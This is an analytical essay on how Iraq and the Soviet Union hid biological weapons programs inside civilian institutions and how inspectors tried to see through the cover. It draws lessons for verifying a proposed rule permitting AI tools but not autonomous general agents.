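# Legitimate civilian institutions as cover for prohibited research programs

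## Cover institutions and the rules they evade

A cover institution is an organisation with a believable civilian purpose that houses or disguises a forbidden program. In February 1995, United Nations inspectors visited Al Hakam, a cover institution at a remote site about an hour south-west of Baghdad, with guard towers and a barbed-wire fence. Iraq had declared it as a plant for biological pesticide and for single-cell protein, an additive to chicken feed. There were three chickens on the site. The plant had fermentation tanks, controllers and piping, which both products need. The Iraqis had taken the tanks from several other plants and welded them together with pipes of different sizes. Jonathan Tucker, a member of the inspection team, thought the result was crude but good enough to grow anthrax.

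Al Hakam was Iraq's main factory for biological weapons agents, but inspectors disagreed about whether it was a weapons plant. The Christian Science Monitor's *The inspections maze* recounts that French and Russian inspectors argued that a weapons plant would need ventilation and containment to protect its staff, and Al Hakam had almost none. Americans and Britons suspected that Iraq had left the equipment out so that people would conclude it was not a weapons plant. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological weapons agents there in bulk.

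The Soviet Union and South Africa also hid weapons research behind civilian institutions in the late twentieth century. Their methods are relevant to AI policy, where some writers want governments to let companies build AI tools but not AI systems that act on their own across many kinds of work. Under such a rule, a company that sells permitted tools could hide forbidden research, much as a feed plant did in Iraq.

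### Three arrangements

Fermenters are dual-use, a term for equipment, skills or research that serve both permitted and forbidden ends. In biology, it covers nearly everything. Two UN bodies inspected Iraq's weapons programs after the 1991 Gulf War: UNSCOM, which sent the 1995 team, and its successor UNMOVIC. UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005) concludes that all biological production equipment and materials are dual-use, with no feature that points unambiguously to weapons. Missile and chemical weapons inspectors had an easier time, because some missile components and precursor chemicals have no permitted use. Chemical inspectors also had more material to look for. A militarily significant stock of chemical weapons weighs several tons, Tucker told The Christian Science Monitor, while a biological one can weigh only kilograms. And because micro-organisms multiply, a government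 that has destroyed its biological weapons can replace them from a single vial of seed stock.

A government that wants to exploit this ambiguity can put a secret program inside a civilian body that also does real civilian work. The largest example is Biopreparat, a Soviet biotechnology organisation. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014), a statement submitted to the US House of Representatives, calls it "nominally civilian" and lists it as one of the program's four main components, alongside facilities of the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. The civilian account of such an institution is true but omits the secret program.

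Diversion means using a real civilian facility for forbidden work, temporarily or in part. In 1990 Iraq diverted Al Dawrah, a plant that a foreign company had built to make foot-and-mouth disease vaccine. The Iraqis suspended vaccine production, put up a few brick walls and made botulinum toxin. UNMOVIC found diversion especially difficult to detect because it was brief and required only minor changes to the plant.

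Al Hakam, by contrast, was a weapons site that was later given a civilian label. Iraq built it for weapons between March and December 1988, without foreign contractors, and classified its location and purpose. In May 1991, after the war, Iraq had to account for its biological facilities to the United Nations, and it presented Al Hakam as a site for the future production of vaccines or single-cell protein. Because the plant was designed for weapons, an inspector can look for features that do not fit those products. Al Dawrah had no such mismatch because it was a vaccine plant.

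The remaining arrangement is the front company, a firm that looks private and independent but that a hidden sponsor controls and funds. South Africa's military used research companies of this kind in the 1980s for Project Coast, its chemical and biological weapons program. Financial investigators use the term slightly differently, for a business that hides illicit money, but their distinction between front companies and shell companies is still useful here. *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018), a study by FATF and the Egmont Group, two international bodies that work against money laundering, defines a shell company as one with no independent operations, significant assets or employees, and a front company as a fully functioning business. A visitor to a front company may therefore find real laboratories, staff and paying customers. The deception concerns who owns the firm and who receives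 its results, which a visit will not reveal.

These arrangements can overlap. A front company may do honest contract work alongside its work for the sponsor, and a site built for weapons may start making its declared product once inspections begin. The distinction still matters because a check that works against one arrangement can fail against another. Comparing the building with its declared product might expose Al Hakam, but Al Dawrah would have passed. Inspectors who visited Al Dawrah between 1991 and 1995 took it for a legitimate facility, partly because they saw no change to its original design.

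### What the Biological Weapons Convention forbids

The main rule these programs had to evade was the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, and it has 189 states parties, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

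Article I commits states never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain a biological agent or toxin whose type or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". (Prophylactic means disease-preventing.) They must also renounce weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. The article does not list forbidden organisms. The legal scholar Tuzmukhamedov, in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling*, calls the test one of "type/quantity/purpose". A vaccine maker may therefore lawfully hold a culture of anthrax bacteria that would put a weapons laboratory in breach.

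A fermenter falls under neither part of the article, because it is not a biological agent and is not designed to deliver one to a target. Whether the convention allows what is grown in it depends on the purpose, and the permitted purposes are broad. Tuzmukhamedov notes that the convention defines peaceful purposes only by naming some permitted activities, and that it does not ban research on defence against biological weapons. Article X encourages states to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful use. There are good grounds for this approach, since a treaty that banned the equipment would have shut vaccine factories.

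Under Article I, the legality of a fermenter depends on its purpose, so a civilian explanation can serve as a legal defence as well as mislead a visitor. If a treaty banned every fermenter above a certain size, a story about chicken feed would be no defence, because the tank itself would be the violation. Under Article I, the accuser has to show that feed is not the true reason for the tank, and the tank provides little evidence of that. A hospital laboratory can justify a few flasks of bacteria, but feed and pesticide are bulk products and can justify thousands of litres, which makes them attractive cover for a government that wants a large capacity.

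Article I limits types and quantities, which an inspector can check. A plant that holds far more material than its product could ever use has no justification for the excess, whatever its managers intend. But the convention makes no provision for letting inspectors in.

An earlier draft went further than the convention signed in 1972, which covers development and production but does not mention research. Britain tabled the draft in Geneva on 10 July 1969, and CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019), part of a chronology of chemical and biological warfare policy, reproduces the text. States would have undertaken not to conduct, assist or permit research, but only if it was aimed at producing forbidden agents. This ban was already missing from the identical drafts that the United States and the Soviet bloc submitted on 5 August 1971, which the Office of the Historian's *Draft Convention on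 the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* preserves. Leitenberg counts two key deletions in the US–Soviet text: the ban on research and the provisions for on-site verification.

The "on-site verification" in the British draft consisted of investigations after a complaint, with no routine inspections. A state that believed somebody had used biological weapons against it could go to the UN Secretary-General, who would investigate without delay, but a state that suspected secret production or research had to go to the Security Council. Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky (1991), in *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament*, point out that an investigation of production or stockpiling would have needed a request from the Council under the British draft too. In a parliamentary answer of November 1971, the British government named the express ban on use and the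 procedure for complaints of use as the main things that set its own version apart (Hansard 1971).

The lost procedure would therefore have changed little for a hidden laboratory. The loss of the ban on research matters more, because a cover institution may do nothing but research for years. Under the ban, a project to develop a weapon would have been a breach from its first experiment, before anyone had grown an agent in quantity, although the accuser would still have had to prove what the research was for.

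The final text offers two remedies: states consult one another about problems under Article V, and a state may complain to the Security Council under Article VI. Any permanent member of the Council, including the Soviet Union, could veto an investigation. According to Meselson and colleagues, the United States didn't ask for more because it had already decided to give up its biological weapons whatever others did, and it expected talks on inspection to be slow and difficult. The Soviet Union, they explain, preferred that each country verify compliance by its own means. Sweden and others proposed stronger measures without success. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of the same period, by contrast, relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency to check compliance. States later tried and failed to add inspections to the BWC, and they were still negotiating compliance and verification in August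 2026, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

UNSCOM inspected Al Hakam under a Security Council resolution that followed Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, not under the BWC. Iraq had signed the convention but had not ratified it when Meselson and colleagues wrote in 1991. Even with the powers the resolution gave it, UNSCOM needed almost four years from its first visit to Al Hakam, in September 1991, to get an admission from Iraq.

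### The proposed tool-only rule for AI

A tool-only rule would let developers build AI tools but not autonomous general agents. An AI tool does a bounded job under a person's direction, such as transcribing speech, searching a set of documents or predicting the shape of a protein. Coding assistants, which write, explain and correct software for a programmer, are also tools. An autonomous general agent pursues goals over many steps and across many kinds of task with little human direction.

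The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes the fullest case for a line of this sort in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He separates three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He would bar systems that combine all three at or above the level of the most capable humans because, he argues, people could not control them. He calls everything short of that combination "Tool AI". His chapter on what to build instead, *Engineering the future*, gives examples. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but narrow. A small language model is general but neither autonomous nor very capable. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, is highly capable at that one game.

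Aguirre would still allow systems with two of the properties, under closer management. Aguirre asks that people stay centrally involved in what a system does and make the important decisions themselves. If a system acts alone, its makers should guarantee limits on what it can do, which means giving a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. A tool-only rule is stricter in one respect, because it bans all autonomous general agents. Aguirre's test could allow one of middling ability to run unattended for days.

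Other proposals try to make autonomy measurable. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) suggests that regulators set a maximum level of agency, much as they set emission standards, and prohibit further development beyond it. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) would define, for each type of agent, which actions it may take by itself and how many it may take in a row before a human has to step in. The paper concedes that developers and deployers would write both definitions. It also suggests that the agent could count its own steps and shut down at the limit. This is a sensible precaution for an honest company but weak evidence for an inspector, since the company that set the limit can presumably raise it.

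The tool-only rule is a proposal that no government had made law by December 2026. The closest international proposals would instead set limits based mainly on the amount of computation used to train a model. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) discusses how governments could keep the option of restraining AI development in case they later want to. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but said that the political will for it did not yet exist.

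Something like the distinction operates on a small scale. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a study of the rules that popular open-source software projects set for contributors, found projects that accept code written with AI help but reject unsupervised agents. The maintainers of the Python libraries attrs and requests both ban "unsupervised agentic tools", and those of DSPy, a framework for building with language models, threaten a permanent ban for accounts that submit work from fully autonomous agents. These rules govern who may contribute to a project and place no limit on what a company may build, but they show that people who work with both kinds of system every day think the line is worth drawing. They draw it at supervision, which depends as much on how a system is run as on how it is built.

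Article I covers agents based on their purpose, while a tool-only rule would cover systems based on what they can do. That would be harder to test than it sounds, because an inspector would rarely start with a finished forbidden system. The inspector would see programmers, source code and a bill for computing time, all as dual-use as a fermenter, and the company would say they were for the coding assistant it sells.

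The Soviet, Iraqi and South African cases can therefore help show what a real civilian purpose hides and what it leaves visible. UNMOVIC learned from Al Hakam that its teams needed someone who knew how to make single-cell protein, in addition to the biological weapons experts they already had. That person could help judge whether the plant fitted its declared purpose by assessing whether a real producer would have chosen its design, equipment, staff and budget.

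## Biopreparat: Soviet weapons research inside a civilian agency

Biopreparat was harder to test against its declared purpose than Al Hakam because its declared business was biotechnology in general, which could involve almost any laboratory, fermenter or collection of dangerous bacteria. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) describes it as the Soviet "state pharmaceutical agency" and says its primary function was to develop and produce biological weapons. Ken Alibek, an army colonel trained as a physician, was its first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992.

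Outsiders know the program mostly through people who worked in it. Russia keeps the records classified, and as of 2006 nobody from the Soviet Defence Ministry had spoken truthfully about the military side (Zilinskas, *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*). Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who published a history of the program in 2012, interviewed about a dozen of its former scientists. Leitenberg also draws on Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992 that researchers obtained in 2006. The evidence is therefore much better for the civilian agency than for the military laboratories it served.

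### A secret decree and an open one

At the end of the 1960s, Soviet biology lagged well behind Western biology, and the scientists who wanted to catch up needed money. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a protein chemist, was one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo in the early 1970s. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) recounts that he sent a memorandum to the Communist Party's Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971, urging it to use modern biotechnology to develop biological weapons. The story comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, the program's first defector, who knew the memorandum's contents only from friends in the Academy of Sciences. In a remark that may be apocryphal, Ovchinnikov complained that nobody at the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

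Several former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons research and used it to gain political power and money for the scientists he favoured. In lecture slides for CISSM, his research centre at the University of Maryland, Leitenberg similarly writes that the scientists behind the proposal were competing for funds to do molecular genetics. If this is right, the civilian science was more than a cover, because these scientists had proposed weapons work to get funding for modern biology and had good reason to spend some of the money on it.

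A top-secret edict of 1971 gave biotechnology high military priority and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. An open edict of 1974 set up a broad program to develop biotechnology for use in "Medicine, Agriculture, and Industry", as its title put it. Zilinskas treats the 1974 edict as real policy, since the same techniques promised benefits for farming, drugs and public health. The edict also provided a public explanation for the Soviet Union's heavy spending on molecular biology, and for some of the money that explanation was true. Counting new laboratories would not have revealed which edict each one served.

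Accounts date Biopreparat's founding to either 1971 or 1973, apparently because a secret edict called for the agency in 1971 and the government set it up in 1973. Zilinskas quotes a later head of Ovchinnikov's old institute, who also lists a 1973 decree as the earliest of three that governed the work and describes their purpose as "biosecurity".

The Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the biological weapons program while Soviet diplomats were settling the text of the BWC. Leitenberg dates the approval to the very end of 1971, and the Soviet Union signed the convention in April 1972. According to Zilinskas, the program was classified even more highly than the nuclear one because international law was about to forbid it. A government can admit that it has a nuclear weapons laboratory and keep the work there secret, but once the convention was in force, the Soviet Union could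 not admit to having a biological weapons laboratory at all, so it needed another public explanation for its laboratories.

### The agency and the military laboratories

Biopreparat officially belonged to the civilian economy, but in practice its weapons institutes followed the directives of the 15th Directorate, the Defence Ministry department that ran biological warfare. The Military-Industrial Commission, which supervised the development of all Soviet weapons, also oversaw the program. Biopreparat's official title, the Main Directorate of the Council of Soviet Ministers, gave no indication of its work. Accounts disagree about whether its parent was the health ministry, the medical industry or the microbiological industry.

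Leitenberg and Zilinskas identify these as the main sites:

| Branch | Site | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | Obolensk, Moscow region | Bacteria |
| Biopreparat | Koltsovo, Novosibirsk region (the Vector institute) | Viruses |
| Biopreparat | Leningrad (now St Petersburg) | Peptides and formulation |
| Biopreparat | Lyubuchany, Moscow region | Immunology and vaccines |
| Biopreparat | Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan | Development and production |
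| Defence Ministry | Kirov | Microbiology |
| Defence Ministry | Zagorsk (now Sergiyev Posad) | Virology |
| Defence Ministry | Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) | "Military technical problems" |
| Defence Ministry | Vozrozhdeniye Island, Aral Sea | Open-air tests |
| Agriculture Ministry | Pokrov, Vladimir and others | Diseases of livestock and crops |

According to Leitenberg's slides, Biopreparat had about 40 facilities besides its five main institutes. In his congressional testimony, he put the total for the whole program at 40 to 50. None of these counts is official.

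Some of these facilities, including Berdsk, Omutninsk and Penza, were mobilization plants, which the government held in reserve for war. Leitenberg estimates that there were at least seven or eight, and that together they could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. A mobilization plant doesn't need to stock any agent in peacetime, so an inspector might miss the most incriminating evidence and find only a factory with more capacity and heavier protection than its current work requires. Leitenberg thinks the plants show that the military intended to use the weapons. He adds that it could not have been planning to retaliate in kind, because the United States had given up its own program.

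Accounts differ on how important Biopreparat was to the Soviet weapons programme. Alibek and Handelman call it the hub of the system, while Zilinskas, in his 2006 article, regards the Defence Ministry's part as larger and more important. Much of the difference is probably because Alibek worked at Biopreparat, and the military laboratories have never released their own account. But the division of labour fits Zilinskas's view better. The ministry's laboratories had been making weapons for decades by traditional breeding and selection of microbes, and every agent the Soviet Union stockpiled came from that work. Biopreparat contributed genetic engineering. By 1990 its new agents had passed their tests, but none had been stockpiled.

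Genetic engineering was new, and the people who understood it worked in universities and the Academy of Sciences. A pharmaceutical agency could employ them without enlisting them in the military, which helps explain why the government used a civilian agency as cover for this part of the weapons research.

### Three levels of explanation

Soviet officials called a prepared cover story a "legend" and told different versions to people with different clearances. Leitenberg's slides describe how this worked at Biopreparat.

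A Biopreparat institute had an "open legend", a cover story that it did civilian work. According to Leitenberg, about 15% of the work really was civilian, but he does not break the figure down by staff, money or projects, so it is only a rough guide. Even a small share gave the institute something to tell the local population and some real projects to show visitors.

The closed legend was for people who could see that the open legend was incomplete. It held that the institute worked on defence against biological attack, as part of a program called Problem 5. This explained the guards, the dangerous pathogens and the refusal to discuss them, which the open legend could not. Zilinskas gives the example of a regional official who grew curious about the local Biopreparat institute. The institute would tell him that its research was defensive and therefore secret. He would probably think he now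 knew the truth, and since the BWC allows defensive research, he would have learned of nothing illegal.

Problem 5 was a real defensive program, led by the Health Ministry's anti-plague system, a network of institutes and field stations that protected the country from dangerous diseases. Its scientists, except perhaps some directors, did not know about Ferment, the offensive program against people, but scientists on Ferment knew about Problem 5 and used it. Anti-plague researchers who studied microbes from the field had orders to report especially virulent strains to Biopreparat and the Defence Ministry. From 1983 to 1990, the anti-plague institute in Volgograd also worked closely with the Biopreparat institutes at Obolensk and Lyubuchany on two animal diseases that can infect people. Anyone who checked the closed legend would have found scientists who believed in their defensive work, as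 well as joint projects with Biopreparat.

Only people with "F clearance" officially knew that the program's purpose was offensive. At Vector, 30 of the 4,200 staff had it.

Igor Domaradskij, who headed Biopreparat's research council, did not believe that the secrecy fooled many of the others. He remarked that only someone with the milk still wet on his lips could fail "to understand what the work was for". But Zilinskas writes that most of the scientists, engineers and technicians did not know the ultimate purpose of their work. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as knowing. The figure of 30 covers only the people the managers had told, and others may have worked it out. Former employees also have an obvious reason to say they had no idea. Yet Domaradskij saw the plans of many institutes, while a technician who handled one step of one project had far less information. Most of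 Vector's staff could truthfully have said to an inspector that nobody had told them about a weapons program, though some might have had suspicions worth hearing.

The KGB kept two departments in every institute to control security, records and communications. Soviet officials supposed that the United States had hidden a weapons program in companies and universities, and KGB officers occasionally briefed staff on the American threat, but they never presented any evidence. Scientists at the Defence Ministry's laboratories knew about the Biological Weapons Convention, and their superiors assured them that the Americans were breaking it too. Biopreparat scientists say that nobody told them the convention existed. They could have read in *Pravda*, the party newspaper, that it had entered into force, but *Pravda* did not print Article I, which contains the ban, or Article II, which requires states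 to destroy their existing stocks.

Officers at Biopreparat also needed personal cover. Alibek never wore his uniform and carried two internal passports, one that showed his military rank and one that identified him as a civilian employee.

### Pasechnik's defection and the protests of 1990

Western governments suspected a Soviet weapons program long before they knew what Biopreparat was. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and caused an epidemic. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times, and the Soviet foreign ministry accused them of harming the Biological Weapons Convention and détente. By 1984 the US government was formally accusing the Soviet Union of maintaining an offensive program, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*. But the Sverdlovsk plant belonged to the Defence Ministry, so the accident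 revealed little about pharmaceutical institutes elsewhere. Leitenberg and Zilinskas rate American intelligence on the Soviet program as meagre and often dubious for the 1970s and only a little better for the 1980s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of their book.

During a visit to France in 1989, Pasechnik, the director of Biopreparat's institute in Leningrad, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. Within hours, British officials had checked his identity and flown him to England. The public learned his name only in 1994, from a British newspaper.

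Pasechnik more likely defected in October 1989 than in March, the date Zilinskas gives in his 2016 paper. Leitenberg gives October in both his slides and his testimony. October also fits the timing of the first British and American protest, which the two governments made in spring 1990 after questioning Pasechnik for several months.

The date of that protest is also uncertain, since Leitenberg gives mid-March 1990 in his testimony and 15 May in his slides. The May date has better support. The slides name the Soviet official who received the protest and mention a memorandum about the program sent to Mikhail Gorbachev that month by Lev Zaikov, the party secretary for the defence industry. Even the testimony dates the start of the high-level appeals to Gorbachev to May.

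The Politburo had by then been discussing the program for more than three years. Because negotiations on a chemical weapons treaty had raised the prospect of foreign inspectors at Soviet sites, it worked from November 1986 on a timetable for destroying the stocks of biological agents and the machinery for filling weapons. These were the parts of the program that an inspector could most easily recognise, and the Politburo meant to keep the rest. The original deadline was 18 months, but the Defence Ministry and Biopreparat obtained repeated extensions, and destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989. Advanced research continued throughout this period.

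The Military-Industrial Commission and Biopreparat wrote the Soviet reply to the protest themselves. When Alibek delivered it to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, Karpov told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true." The program had to be hidden from the foreign ministry, among other institutions, because the ministry's diplomats defended the Soviet record abroad. By Leitenberg's account, only four men in the leadership knew everything: Gorbachev, Zaikov, the defence minister and the head of the KGB. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, had to seek out information before he could deal with his American counterpart.

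American and British leaders, ministers and ambassadors raised the Soviet weapons program as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. They did so privately because they hoped for a quiet settlement and did not want to weaken Gorbachev. Gorbachev first said he would find out, and later said the Soviet Union had no such program. Leitenberg is certain, based on the Politburo documents, that Gorbachev knew the program existed.

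### What the visitors saw in January 1991

Gorbachev invited the British and Americans to visit Biopreparat. Officials on both sides then spent months negotiating the number of sites, the length of the visits, the size of the team, the vaccinations its members needed and what they could record. The institutes used the time to clean up and prepare cover stories for the visitors.

In January 1991 a joint team of no more than 15 people, including interpreters, visited institutes in Obolensk, Koltsovo, Lyubuchany and Leningrad. The two governments had picked these institutes because Pasechnik knew them well and could describe what should be there. Without his description, the visitors would have had nothing to compare the sites against, because the hosts did not let them work with documents and sampling was disputed.

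At Obolensk, Soviet officials closed parts of the main research building, including the plague laboratories and chambers for testing airborne germs, citing quarantine rules. The two sides also argued over access to a chamber built to withstand explosions. A germ test chamber seldom needs to be blast-proof unless someone intends to spread the germs with explosives, and the officials knew that a close inspection would be damaging.

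At Koltsovo, technicians admitted that the institute was working on smallpox. Senior officials then contradicted them, but could not properly explain why the virus was there. Cover stories can fail this way when officials know what visitors are supposed to hear but technicians simply answer a question about their work.

Staff at Pasechnik's own institute in Leningrad claimed that its test chambers were for agricultural projects and that milling machines inside sealed enclosures were for grinding salt. They also misrepresented their research on plague. Someone who had never met Pasechnik might have found each answer odd but been unable to refute it. The sites matched what Pasechnik had described, and the official explanations did not fit the equipment, although no single room proved that the Soviet Union was making weapons.

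Alibek took part in these visits on the Soviet side, and in December 1991 he joined the Soviet team that toured American sites in return. He left for the United States in the autumn of 1992 and confirmed that the Soviet hosts had deceived the visitors. Pasechnik had known a few institutes in depth, but Alibek could describe the whole agency because he had worked at its headquarters.

Historians accept some parts of Alibek's story more readily than others. In *Biohazard* he describes a 1988 meeting at which a general told him of a decision to arm SS-18 intercontinental missiles with disease agents, which he says had "never been considered before." Leitenberg objects that work on such a missile began in the 1970s, stalled and was never finished. He adds that Alibek had not mentioned it in his debriefings and that American intelligence agencies do not believe the weapon existed. The memoir describes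 a planning session, so the meeting could have taken place even though no weapon came of it. Alibek is a more reliable witness on Biopreparat's offices, passports and cover stories, which he dealt with every day. Zilinskas observes in his 2016 paper that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know how the leadership made decisions about biological warfare.

### The Trilateral Statement and its collapse

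The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, was more willing to talk. Under American pressure, he publicly admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive program, and on 11 April he issued a decree ending it. He also promised to dismiss the officials in charge, who had advised him in January to continue the program, but he never did.

Another defector from the Leningrad institute then reported that illicit work was continuing. In September 1992 Britain and the United States got Russia to sign the Trilateral Statement, in which Russia acknowledged the Soviet violation and agreed to visits to any non-military biological site, at any time, to clear up doubts. Leitenberg writes that the statement also committed Russia to opening the Defence Ministry's laboratories. It provided for scientific exchanges and reports to legislatures, among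 other things, but the three governments carried out only the visits to civilian sites.

In November 1992, a commission of Russian academics investigated the Leningrad institute on Yeltsin's orders, with British and American observers present. The observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators looked on. The commission found nothing improper, and the observers went home frustrated.

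The British government gave Parliament two different counts of the sites visited. An April answer in Hansard (1994) lists five non-military sites, with visits in November 1992, September 1993 and January 1994. A later answer in Hansard lists four, which officials visited from 5 to 16 October 1993 and from 10 to 21 January 1994. The extra site is presumably the Leningrad institute, where the foreigners had formally been observers. The first pair of visits probably took place in October rather than September 1993, since the later answer gives exact days.

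The four sites were the Agriculture Ministry's virology institute at Pokrov, the chemical plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk, and Obolensk, which the teams visited for a second time. Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk showed signs of biological weapons work since 1975. The teams found large production halls in hardened buildings, chambers for testing aerosols and space for weapons-filling lines. Containment was much heavier than the current work needed, the opposite of the mismatch at Al Hakam.

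Property lines caused an unforeseen problem. Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations that the visitors also wanted to see. The Russian hosts defined each site by its legal owner, so a team could stand next to a suspicious building and have no right to enter it. The hosts would open these neighbouring organisations only if the visitors gave up another site on their list. At Pokrov, they denied any connection with an associated institute.

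Russian teams made return visits to three American sites and one British site in February and March 1994. The negotiators then turned to the military laboratories. At a meeting in London in April 1994, the British and Americans gave a confidential account of their past programs, but the Russians gave none. At a second meeting in Moscow that autumn, the Russians gave a presentation, but it fell far short of what the other two governments expected.

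Leitenberg holds that the Defence Ministry and the Military-Industrial Commission deliberately killed the process. Their negotiators insisted on settling every definition and procedure before anyone could visit a military site, and demanded access to American military medical laboratories overseas. They also reversed concessions that Russian diplomats had made. The proposed rules would have limited each visit to two days and to part of a location. This supports Leitenberg's view, but the Western governments also lost interest. They had other business with Russia that seemed more likely to succeed. The Russian foreign minister wrote to the US secretary of state in April 1996 but got no answer, and there were no further meetings.

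### Open institutes and closed ones

The negotiations had failed, but American and European donors gained access to at least the civilian part of the former Soviet program by paying weapons institutes to convert to civilian work. The institutes badly needed income because Biopreparat's budget had been shrinking since the late 1980s, and the economic crisis of the 1990s made the shortage worse. Leitenberg concludes that the arrangement assured the donors that the Biopreparat and Agriculture Ministry facilities were doing legitimate research and business. He also finds that almost no weapons expertise leaked abroad. Iran tried hard in 1997 to recruit at Vector and Obolensk, two of Biopreparat's four leading institutes, but none of the ten or twelve people known to have gone to Iran came from any of the four.

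The assurance has limits, because donors learned what a laboratory was doing at the time but seldom much about its past. Many of the senior directors who had run illicit projects kept their posts. Conversion was also easier for Biopreparat than for an openly military body, since its institutes already had civilian names, some civilian work and a public policy that called for more of it.

The Defence Ministry's laboratories at Kirov, Sergiyev Posad and Yekaterinburg had no such need for foreign money and have never admitted inspectors. Zilinskas noted in 2016 that Russia's anti-plague institutes were also closed to outsiders. They remain secretive. In October 2026, the Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia's anti-plague laboratory* described conflicting official accounts of how an employee of a plague institute had died, though the conflict is not evidence of weapons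 work.

The US State Department (2025) assesses that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons program in violation of Articles I and II of the BWC. It says Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet program and has developed it further. The department points to costly renovations at Sergiyev Posad, which continued in 2024, to a Russian law that makes it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet program, and to annual declarations in which Russia reports "nothing new to declare" about its biodefence research. It adds that Russia has never declared any of its military sites.

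American officials have long made similar charges. The Arms Control Association (2005) reported a nearly identical one in that year's compliance report, and NDU Press (2023) quotes another from April 2021. The public evidence is mostly about secrecy and construction, which would also fit a defensive program that Russia prefers to hide. The department may have better evidence that it keeps classified. Its definition of a program also includes research on agents for use as weapons, so the finding does not by itself mean that Russia has a stockpile. The department does say, however, that Russia can produce and deploy such agents.

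Despite Yeltsin's admission, Russia now officially denies that the Soviet Union ever had an offensive program. Leitenberg and Zilinskas are less certain than the State Department. They think Russia may have kept parts of the program, but since no outsider knows what the three military laboratories have done since 1992, they allow that "perhaps the situation is better than might be feared".

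## Al Hakam and Al Dawrah: Iraq's two kinds of cover

Al Hakam was a weapons plant before it had a civilian cover, though short accounts often describe it as a feed plant with a weapons program hidden inside. Iraq relied on secrecy alone when it made biological agents there in 1989 and 1990. It added the feed business in 1991, after the Gulf War, when it had to explain the plant to UN inspectors. The inspectors distrusted Al Hakam from their first visit, but they accepted Al Dawrah, the diverted vaccine factory, as legitimate and probably would have continued to if Iraq had not confessed.

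### A weapons plant without a civilian story

Iraq had put biological work behind a civilian name before. UNMOVIC's *The Biological Weapons Programme*, the full history behind the 2005 summary, traces the program to a research institute that the government founded in 1974. The institute officially belonged to the Ministry of Higher Education and Scientific Research, but the state security service controlled it. The government closed it after about four years and imprisoned some staff for scientific fraud because they had overstated their achievements. Iraqi buyers kept ordering equipment in the institute's name after it closed.

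The program resumed in 1985 at Iraq's main chemical weapons complex, near Samarra, and moved in 1987 to the Technical Research Centre at Salman Pak, south-east of Baghdad. The centre was a branch of the intelligence and security service, under General Hussein Kamel. Salman Pak was too close to the capital for safe large-scale production, so in March 1988 the program chose a site in the desert, which became Al Hakam.

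Foreign companies had largely designed and built the Samarra complex, and the presence of their contractors had exposed its purpose. UNMOVIC thinks Iraq learned from this. At Al Hakam, Iraq used no foreign contractors and ordered equipment in the names of other Iraqi organisations. UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (April 1995) adds that Iraq bought a fermenter for Al Hakam using a falsified end-user certificate, the document in which a buyer declares where a sensitive import will go. The certificate named a different site and organisation. At this stage the deception was in the paperwork, since the site needed no civilian cover story as long as no outsider saw it.

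Export controls hindered Iraq more than foreign intelligence did. Suppliers could not get licences for the large fermenters Iraq wanted for Al Hakam, so it brought in one set from a veterinary laboratory at Abu Ghraib and more equipment from Al Taji, an experimental plant for single-cell protein. Foreign intelligence services had not identified Al Hakam before the war, and the coalition did not bomb it, so it was intact when the Security Council ordered Iraq to disarm in April 1991.

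### A cover story with real products

Iraq's leaders decided not to declare the biological program. Iraq secretly destroyed its biological weapons and agents, and it removed records, decontaminated buildings and rearranged equipment before the first inspectors came. It could hardly omit Al Hakam from its list of biological sites, because defectors might have described the plant and Iraq probably assumed the UN knew about the imported equipment. In May 1991 it declared Al Hakam as a civilian plant, and in June it ratified the BWC.

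In August Iraq made a partial admission, telling the inspectors that Salman Pak had housed military biological research. Its later declarations described a small defensive program of ten people who had written ten papers and made no weapons. This resembled the Soviet closed legend, because a limited and lawful secret could explain awkward traces of a larger one.

The protein story drew on real research that Al Taji had done in the early 1980s, before the weapons program took over the site in 1987. When the inspectors first visited Al Hakam in September 1991, Iraqi officials gave them research reports dated 1980 to 1983. Al Hakam did not exist in those years, so the reports most likely came from Al Taji.

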